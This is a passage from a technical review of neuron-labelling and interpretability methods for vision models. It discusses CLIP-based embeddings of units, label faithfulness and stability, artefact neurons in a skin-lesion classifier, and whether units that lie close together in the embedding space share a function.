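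Both sides' results give reason for the same caution about maps of units. Suppose one unit fires on dogs on lawns, a second on dogs in snow and a third on sheep on lawns. The plain cosine may put the first unit closer to the third, while the projection would probably put it closer to the second. Neither placement is wrong, but the cosine reflects the setting as well as the animal, so if a researcher colours the map by animal, the colours may not separate.

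### Agreement with human judgements

The best evidence that these distances are meaningful to people comes from the user studies in SemanticLens. Dreyer and colleagues recruited more than 218 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace, and showed them sets of ImageNet pictures that activate particular neurons. In separate studies, participants judged how similar two sets were, how clear a set's theme was and whether it contained several themes. The correlations above 0.74 are with these judgements. Similarity scores from newer, more capable CLIP models matched people's judgements more closely than those from older models.

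Participants also saw three sets at a time and had to pick the odd one out. The computed measures often did better than the participants. Dreyer and colleagues point out that workers on this platform have a reason to hurry, so the result may reflect the participants' effort more than CLIP.

CLIP's similarity scores can correlate highly with people's ratings yet disagree with them on fine distinctions. Suppose people rate the similarity of six pairs of units as 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9, while CLIP's scores for the same pairs, on the same scale, are 3, 2, 1, 9, 8 and 7. CLIP separates the unrelated pairs from the related ones but reverses the order within each group, and the correlation is still 0.86. A reader can trust a map's division into animals and vehicles if CLIP gets the large differences right. Concluding that a fox unit is more like a wolf unit than a dog unit would require a separate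 correlation for closely related pairs.

### Written words, attributes, phrasing and association

Some of CLIP's errors are systematic enough to affect where it places units. One comes from its ability to read, which Goh and colleagues exploited to make CLIP mistake a dog for a piggy bank. Suppose an image classifier has one neuron for pizzas and another for large painted letters. If many of the photographs that activate the second neuron show restaurant signs with the word "pizza", CLIP may place the two neurons close together, even if the classifier never learned to read. A researcher could check by replacing the words on the signs and recomputing the second neuron's embedding.

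CLIP also has trouble matching attributes to objects. *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested this with pictures of two objects and a choice of two captions, such as "an orange square and a blue triangle" and the same caption with the colours swapped. On three sets of artificial images, CLIP chose the correct caption 50% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

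CLIP's image and text embeddings each contain information about which attribute belongs to which object. Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read an object's attribute, such as its colour, from the image embedding alone or the text embedding alone. The classifiers were right for 95% to 99% of images and 99% to 100% of texts, on combinations they hadn't seen in training. Accuracy for images fell to about 60% when the picture contained many objects, still far above chance.

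The loss occurs when CLIP compares an image with a text, because the two encoders represent the pairing of attributes and objects in different directions. The weights of the image and text classifiers had a cosine similarity of only 0.09 to 0.20. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a single linear map on the text embeddings, using captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers. With this map, CLIP chose the right caption 94% to 97% of the time, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs of single objects fell slightly.

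If one unit fires on red cubes next to blue spheres and another fires on blue cubes next to red spheres, a search for "a red cube and a blue sphere" would give them almost the same score. The cosine between the two units might not separate them either. The classifiers were trained to find the relevant direction, whereas a cosine weighs that direction along with everything else the pictures share. Cropping the images to the part that activates the unit would help if the unit responds to only one of the objects, since a crop that shows only a red cube has no second object whose color could be mixed up with the cube's.

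The phrasing of a query affects which units a search returns. Tran and Rossetto altered 190 queries from a video-search evaluation without changing their meaning, and compared the rankings of about a million video frames before and after. When they used paraphrases or synonyms, the top results overlapped very little with the original ones. Even adding a full stop to the end of a query changed the top results. Shuffling keywords changed the rankings less than leaving words out, which fits with CLIP's weak encoding of how words relate.

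They define instability as the difference between the two rankings, from 0 to 1, and then relate it to how far the text embedding moved:

$$\text{brittleness} = \log\frac{\text{instability} \times \text{average distance between different queries}}{\text{distance between the two versions}}.$$

For example, suppose different queries are 0.5 apart on average. A full stop that moves the embedding by 0.01 and changes the ranking by 0.1 has a brittleness of $\log 5 = 1.6$. A paraphrase that moves it by 0.2 and changes the ranking by 0.8 has a brittleness of $\log 2 = 0.7$. Tran and Rossetto likewise found that paraphrases changed the results most, but that changes to punctuation and capital letters had the largest effect relative to how far they moved the embedding.

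Their study ranked images, but the same sensitivity could affect the choice of localized units. Suppose neuron A has a cosine of 0.272 with "sofa" and 0.262 with "couch", while neuron B has 0.268 and 0.269. If one place is left in the top five, A gets it for "sofa" and B gets it for "couch". Averaging the embeddings of several phrasings would make the selection less dependent on one word, and reporting how many of the selected units change with the phrasing would show how much it matters.

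CLIP can also give similar vectors to things that go together but are not alike. Tokas and colleagues give the example of "baldness" and "male". In a network trained on faces, a unit for bald heads and a unit for beards could both land near "man", and so near each other, although one responds to missing hair and the other to hair. In a related case, the billiards tables and swimming pools may have ended up together because they share the word "pool".

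To separate such concepts, Tokas and colleagues replace their text vectors with the closest set of vectors at right angles to one another. If "baldness" and "male" have a cosine of 0.6, the new vector for baldness is

$$b' = 1.19\,b - 0.40\,m,$$

where $b$ and $m$ are the old vectors for "baldness" and "male". It has a cosine of 0.95 with the old vector for baldness and 0 with the new vector for "male". The method treats every similarity in the same way, however. If the list contained "dog" and "wolf", it would push them apart too, although their likeness is real.

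## Whether a unit's position predicts what the unit does

A map of units could match people's judgements of meaning perfectly and still mislead them about the model. Readers tend to infer from such a map that a unit's nearest words predict which new images will activate it, and that neighbouring units play the same part in the model's computation. Tests have supported the first inference fairly well, at least in late layers, but there is much less evidence that neighbours share a function.

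### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) give the example of a neuron that fires only for pets. They try four labels for it on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Recall: share of the activating pictures that fit the label | Precision: share of the pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron | Overlap |
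|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" and "pet" both have perfect recall, and "dog", "cat" and "pet" all have the same precision. Only the overlap, the ratio that *Network Dissection* uses, is higher for "pet", the right label, than for the other three.

People often check a neuron's label by judging whether it fits the neuron's top images, as in CLIP-Dissect's evaluation. This measures only recall, so it can't reveal that a label is too broad. The word nearest to the average of a neuron's top images can also be too broad. If a neuron fires only for dogs on lawns, that word may be "dog", although most photographs of dogs don't activate the neuron.

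Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores with two checks. The missing-label check randomly deletes half of a correct label's positive entries, so that, for example, half of the dog photographs no longer count as dogs. The extra-label check wrongly adds random images to the label, doubling the number it covers. A useful score should fall in both checks. To pass, a score had to fall by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for over 90% of units, both in real vision and language models and in simulations. The table shows how often some of the scores fell in the real models.

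| Score | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Difference in mean activation with and without the concept | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Correlation, on top images and random images | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, on all images | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Overlap | 93.6% | 99.8% |

Five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. The score that CLIP-Dissect uses passed with some settings and failed with others.

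Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a neuron fires for exactly the 50 photographs of herons in a set of 50,000. The label "heron" is 100% accurate. A label that also covers 50 random photographs is still 99.9% accurate, but its overlap drops from 1 to 0.5. The difference in mean activation barely changes if 25 of the herons are unlabelled, because the average over the other 25 is about the same as the average over all 50, and the unlabelled herons barely affect the average over everything else. SAE features are active on few images by design, so these failures matter especially for them.

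The choice of images also matters. Correlation failed the extra-label check when half the images were those that activated the neuron most strongly, because this selection makes correlation behave more like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on neurons with known functions, measuring how consistently the correct labels scored above the wrong ones. Correlation on all images reached 0.88 and recall reached 0.67, where 1 is perfect.

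### Do labels survive a change of images?

If a slightly different probing set would have given a neuron another label, the label is a poor guide to how the neuron responds to new images. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a bootstrap to measure how much labels change with the probing set. They drew 100 new sets at random from the original one, allowing repeats, so each lacked about 37% of the original images, and relabelled the neurons with each set. The table shows how often a neuron received its most common label and, in brackets, the average number of labels needed to cover 90% of the runs.

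| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% (3.1) | 51.2% (5.9) | 53.7% (5.6) |
| *Network Dissection* | 79.2% (2.1) | 91.3% (1.3) | 27.8% (7.0) |

In ViT-B/16, even the most common CLIP-Dissect label appeared in only about half the runs. *Network Dissection* was much more stable than CLIP-Dissect in ViT-B/16 but much less stable in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, so neither method is more stable in general. In these figures, a change from "car" to "vehicle" counts the same as a change from "car" to "grass". The figures also don't measure accuracy, since a method that labeled every neuron "dog" would be perfectly stable.

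A unit's position may be steadier than its label. In their user study, Dreyer and colleagues split a neuron's top 20 images into two sets of ten and added a third set of ten from another random neuron. The two sets with the closest averages came from the same neuron over 97% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. This is an easy test, since two random neurons usually differ a lot. Still, it suggests how a unit's label can change while its position hardly does. If two words are almost equally close to the unit, a small movement is enough to change which one is closer.

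Rare concepts cause trouble here too. Yan and colleagues derive a limit on how far a score measured on a sample can be from its true value. For the share of a concept's images that activate a neuron, the error is, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, no larger than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of images that show the concept. With 50 images and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 0.19. A method that picks the best of 1,000 labels needs the limit to hold for all of them at once, which means replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/1000$. The limit then rises to 0.33, so a wrong label could easily beat the right one by luck. Real errors will often be smaller, because the formula allows for the worst case.

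### Generating images to check a label

Researchers can also test a label on images made for the purpose, as Dreyer and colleagues did when they compared SemanticLens with CLIP-Dissect. In ResNet50v2, how useful the nearest word was as a label depended heavily on how deep the layer was. With the Broden labels, the nearest word scored far higher than a random label in the last layer before the output. In the earliest layer they tested, the nearest word scored 0.53 and a random label 0.51, perhaps because none of the labels suit such early neurons.

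Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, built this kind of test into the labelling. They keep neurons whose strong activations stand out clearly from their typical ones, take the 20 images that activate each neuron most strongly, crop them and group them by similarity. They use CLIP to propose two concepts for each group. They then generate pictures of each concept and count how many activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of real photographs do. For one neuron in ResNet-18, CLIP had produced both "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". The neuron responded above the threshold to 98% of the curly-coat pictures and 26% of the beard pictures.

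In the last layer before ResNet-50's output, the average rate was 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect's labels. Part of this gap arises because the method discards concepts with below-average rates and then averages the rest. With three concepts at 40%, 80% and 90%, dropping the worst would raise the average from 70% to 85% without improving any label. When Ji and colleagues left out this step, the average was 72.9%, still 15 points above CLIP-Dissect's.

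Even CLIP-Dissect's figure is encouraging, since only 1% of ordinary photographs pass the threshold. But generated pictures tend to show one large, typical object, so pictures generated from random labels would be a fairer comparison than ordinary photographs.

A label that is too narrow can still get a high rate. Pictures of terriers would activate a dog neuron almost every time, so the label "terrier" would score well even though the neuron also responds to other dogs. As Oikarinen and colleagues point out, tests with generated images generally have this bias, because the only label for each picture is its prompt. A picture generated from the prompt "animal" may show a dog but isn't labeled as one. Researchers could make up for this by also computing the correlation between the label and the neuron's activations on a random sample of real photographs.

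### Similar images, different functions

A correct label predicts what activates a unit, but two units with the same label may have different effects. Dreyer and colleagues therefore distinguish semantic redundancy, where units have similar embeddings, from functional redundancy, where one unit could replace another. Neurons for the stripes of a zebra and of a boarfish, the striped fish in their example, would be close together in CLIP's space, but one would support "zebra" and the other "boarfish".

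Units that lie far apart can also support the same class. Dreyer and colleagues used Concept Relevance Propagation to find which neurons contributed to ResNet50v2's "ox" predictions. Some responded to curved horns, but others to carts, palm trees or Indian people, who appear in many of the training photographs of oxen. The neuron for palm trees also contributed to "thatch", "bell cote" and "swimming trunks". No one could have predicted these classes from its position near the words "palm tree".

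The researchers could predict one of the network's mistakes by combining position with these relevance scores. They needed both, because the embeddings identified what the neurons detect and the scores identified which class they affect. The network's score for "ox" clearly separated real oxen from generated pictures of palm trees, carts or Indian people alone. But when a generated picture showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, with no ox, "ox" was among the network's top five answers more than half the time. Palm trees had much less effect on VGG-16, which didn't rely on a palm-tree neuron for this class.

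### Removing artefact neurons from a skin-lesion model

Finding every unit that carries a concept is a harder test of nearness. Dreyer and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to distinguish melanoma from other skin lesions, and placed the 512 neurons of its second-to-last layer in the space of a CLIP model for skin images. Some neurons lay near labels for rulers, plasters and reddened skin, which shouldn't influence the diagnosis but did. Red skin and blue plasters counted strongly towards "other", and rulers counted slightly more towards "melanoma".

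The researchers removed 40 neurons with such labels. Accuracy on images without artefacts improved slightly, but the model remained highly sensitive to artefacts. Adding a pink tint to clean images still reduced the pruned model's accuracy on non-melanoma lesions by over 20%.

They also tried retraining. They used the top images of the labelled neurons to find training images with artefacts, and removed those images. They then pasted artefacts at random onto other images during training, so that the artefacts no longer predicted the diagnosis. Only this last step greatly reduced the model's sensitivity to artefacts.

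Pruning probably failed partly because some lesions are also red. The list of medically relevant labels included "milky-red globules" and "pink growths". A neuron for pink growths belongs near those labels, so it would survive the pruning, but a pink tint could activate it too.

Looking only at a neuron's top images also misses its weak responses. Suppose the tint changes the model's score by 0.10 through each of the 40 labelled neurons and by only 0.02 through each of the other 472. The labelled neurons then contribute 4.0 in total and the others 9.4, so removing the labelled neurons would leave 70% of the effect.

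The direction of the errors supports this explanation. The red-skin neurons pushed the model towards "other", so if the tint had worked through them, it should have raised accuracy on non-melanoma lesions. In the pruned model the tint lowered that accuracy, presumably through neurons that the search had not flagged and that push towards "melanoma".

A search by nearness can therefore miss most of what represents a concept, even when every unit it returns is correct. It may be enough for finding examples of a problem, which is how it helped with the retraining, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a concept is gone. Retraining doesn't need a complete list of units, because it discourages reliance on the artefact wherever the network represents it.

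Removing units can also affect more than the intended concept. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) selected the units in the image generator Stable Diffusion that respond to each of 40 concepts. For some pairs of concepts, 71% of the units selected for at least one concept were selected for both. Two sets of 100 units with that overlap would share about 83, so removing the units for one concept could easily damage the other. The paper recommends fine-tuning such units instead of deleting them.

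### Are features that are easy to name good for steering?

Researchers could steer a model by picking the features nearest to a word if a well-fitting label guaranteed control over the output. Kulkarni and colleagues scored CLIP's SAE features on both label fit and steering, then repeated the analysis with two other models: a version of LLaVA that uses DINOv2, and UnCLIP, which generates images from CLIP embeddings. The table uses their counts to compare features whose labels fit better than average with those whose labels fit worse, showing what share of each group also had an above-average steering score.

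| Model being steered | Features that are easy to name | Features that are hard to name |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 49% | 41% |
| LLaVA with DINOv2 | 46% | 42% |
| UnCLIP | 45% | 58% |

Easy-to-name features score slightly higher than hard-to-name ones at steering LLaVA, but the way Kulkarni and colleagues measure steering may explain the difference. They compare LLaVA's answer with the feature's label, so a wrong label also lowers the steering score. For UnCLIP, they compare the generated picture with the feature's top images instead of its label, and hard-to-name features score higher.

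The cutoff makes little difference to this comparison. When Kulkarni and colleagues lowered the threshold to the average steering score of CLIP's original neurons, 29% of the features counted as both easy to name and steerable, up from 19%. But easy-to-name features were still only slightly more likely to be steerable than hard-to-name ones (75% versus 71%).

Hard-to-name features also contributed more to reconstructing CLIP's activations. Among features that steered poorly, switching off a hard-to-name one raised the SAE's error about 11 times as much as switching off an easy-to-name one. Among features that steered well, the ratio was about three. A map that shows only features with clear names would leave out much of what the SAE uses to represent an image.

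Kulkarni and colleagues then replaced the least useful features with new units trained to match named concepts. The new units fit their labels best, scoring 0.32 compared with 0.24 for the SAE features the team kept. They scored lower on steering, at 0.23 compared with 0.26, but the team had kept those SAE features partly because they steered well. Both groups steered better than the original SAE, which averaged 0.20. Training a unit to match a name may therefore help with steering, but less than it helps with naming.

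How well a unit steers also depends on the model that uses it. For 1,329 concepts with a trained unit in both LLaVA and UnCLIP, the correlation between the two steering scores was only 0.06. Some of the disagreement arises because the two systems take their activations from different CLIP models and layers. But a concept's position in the shared space is the same for both systems, so position can't explain why steering towards the concept works in one and fails in the other.

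### How to test whether neighbours share a function

To find out whether two units share a function, researchers have to change them and compare the effects. MICLIP's interventions changed five units at once, so they can't show whether any two of them do the same thing. Let $\Delta_i$ be the list of average changes in the model's class scores when researchers switch off unit $i$. The functional similarity of two units is then

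$$F_{ij} = \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_j).$$

The zebra and boarfish neurons have embeddings with a high cosine, but the similarity between their effects, $\Delta_i$, would be low. For neurons in the last layer before a classifier's output, researchers could compute this similarity without switching any of them off. Each class score is a weighted sum of these neurons' activations, so $\Delta_i$ is proportional to the weights that connect neuron $i$ to the classes.

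Researchers should also switch off the two units together, because removing them one at a time can hide functional redundancy. Suppose removing either of two stripe neurons lowers accuracy on zebras by one point, but removing both lowers it by 12 points. Each neuron can largely make up for the loss of the other, which is good evidence that they are redundant. If removing both lowers accuracy by only two points, they contribute separately to the same class. If removing one affects accuracy only on zebras and removing the other affects it only on boarfish, the neurons are neighbours with different functions.

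Removing any two very active units may do damage, so these results need to be compared with those for pairs of distant units that are active equally often and equally strongly. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) made a similar comparison in a language model. Removing neurons that distinguish the senses of a word, such as "bank" for money or for a river, lowered accuracy at telling the senses apart by 8 percentage points, compared with less than one point for neurons that don't distinguish them.

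Units can have correlated activity without having a measurable function as a group. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) selected neurons that respond to the role a phrase plays in a sentence, such as when something happened or who did it. Activity was more strongly correlated among neurons selected for the same role than among those selected for different roles. Removing the neurons for time lowered the model's score on time phrases by 2.4% to 4.9%, but removing those for location or manner had almost no effect on the scores for those roles. In one of the larger models, removing the neurons for the person acting raised the score for that role by 14.4%.

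Another complication is that units with similar embeddings often fire on the same images, so switching them off will tend to affect the same predictions anyway. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) dealt with a related problem when it asked whether tasks of the same kind rely on the same neurons. Such tasks also have similar wording, so the paper used regression to separate the two influences, and the kind of task still mattered after it had accounted for the wording. For pairs of units in a vision model, a similar regression would be

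$$F_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cos(u_i, u_j) + \beta_2\,\rho_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the unit embeddings, $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between the units' activations on the probing images and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining error. If $\beta_1$ is clearly positive, nearness in the shared space predicts a shared function better than firing together does by itself. Each unit appears in many pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. Researchers could allow for this by shuffling the embeddings among the units many times and checking how often $\beta_1$ comes out as large by chance.
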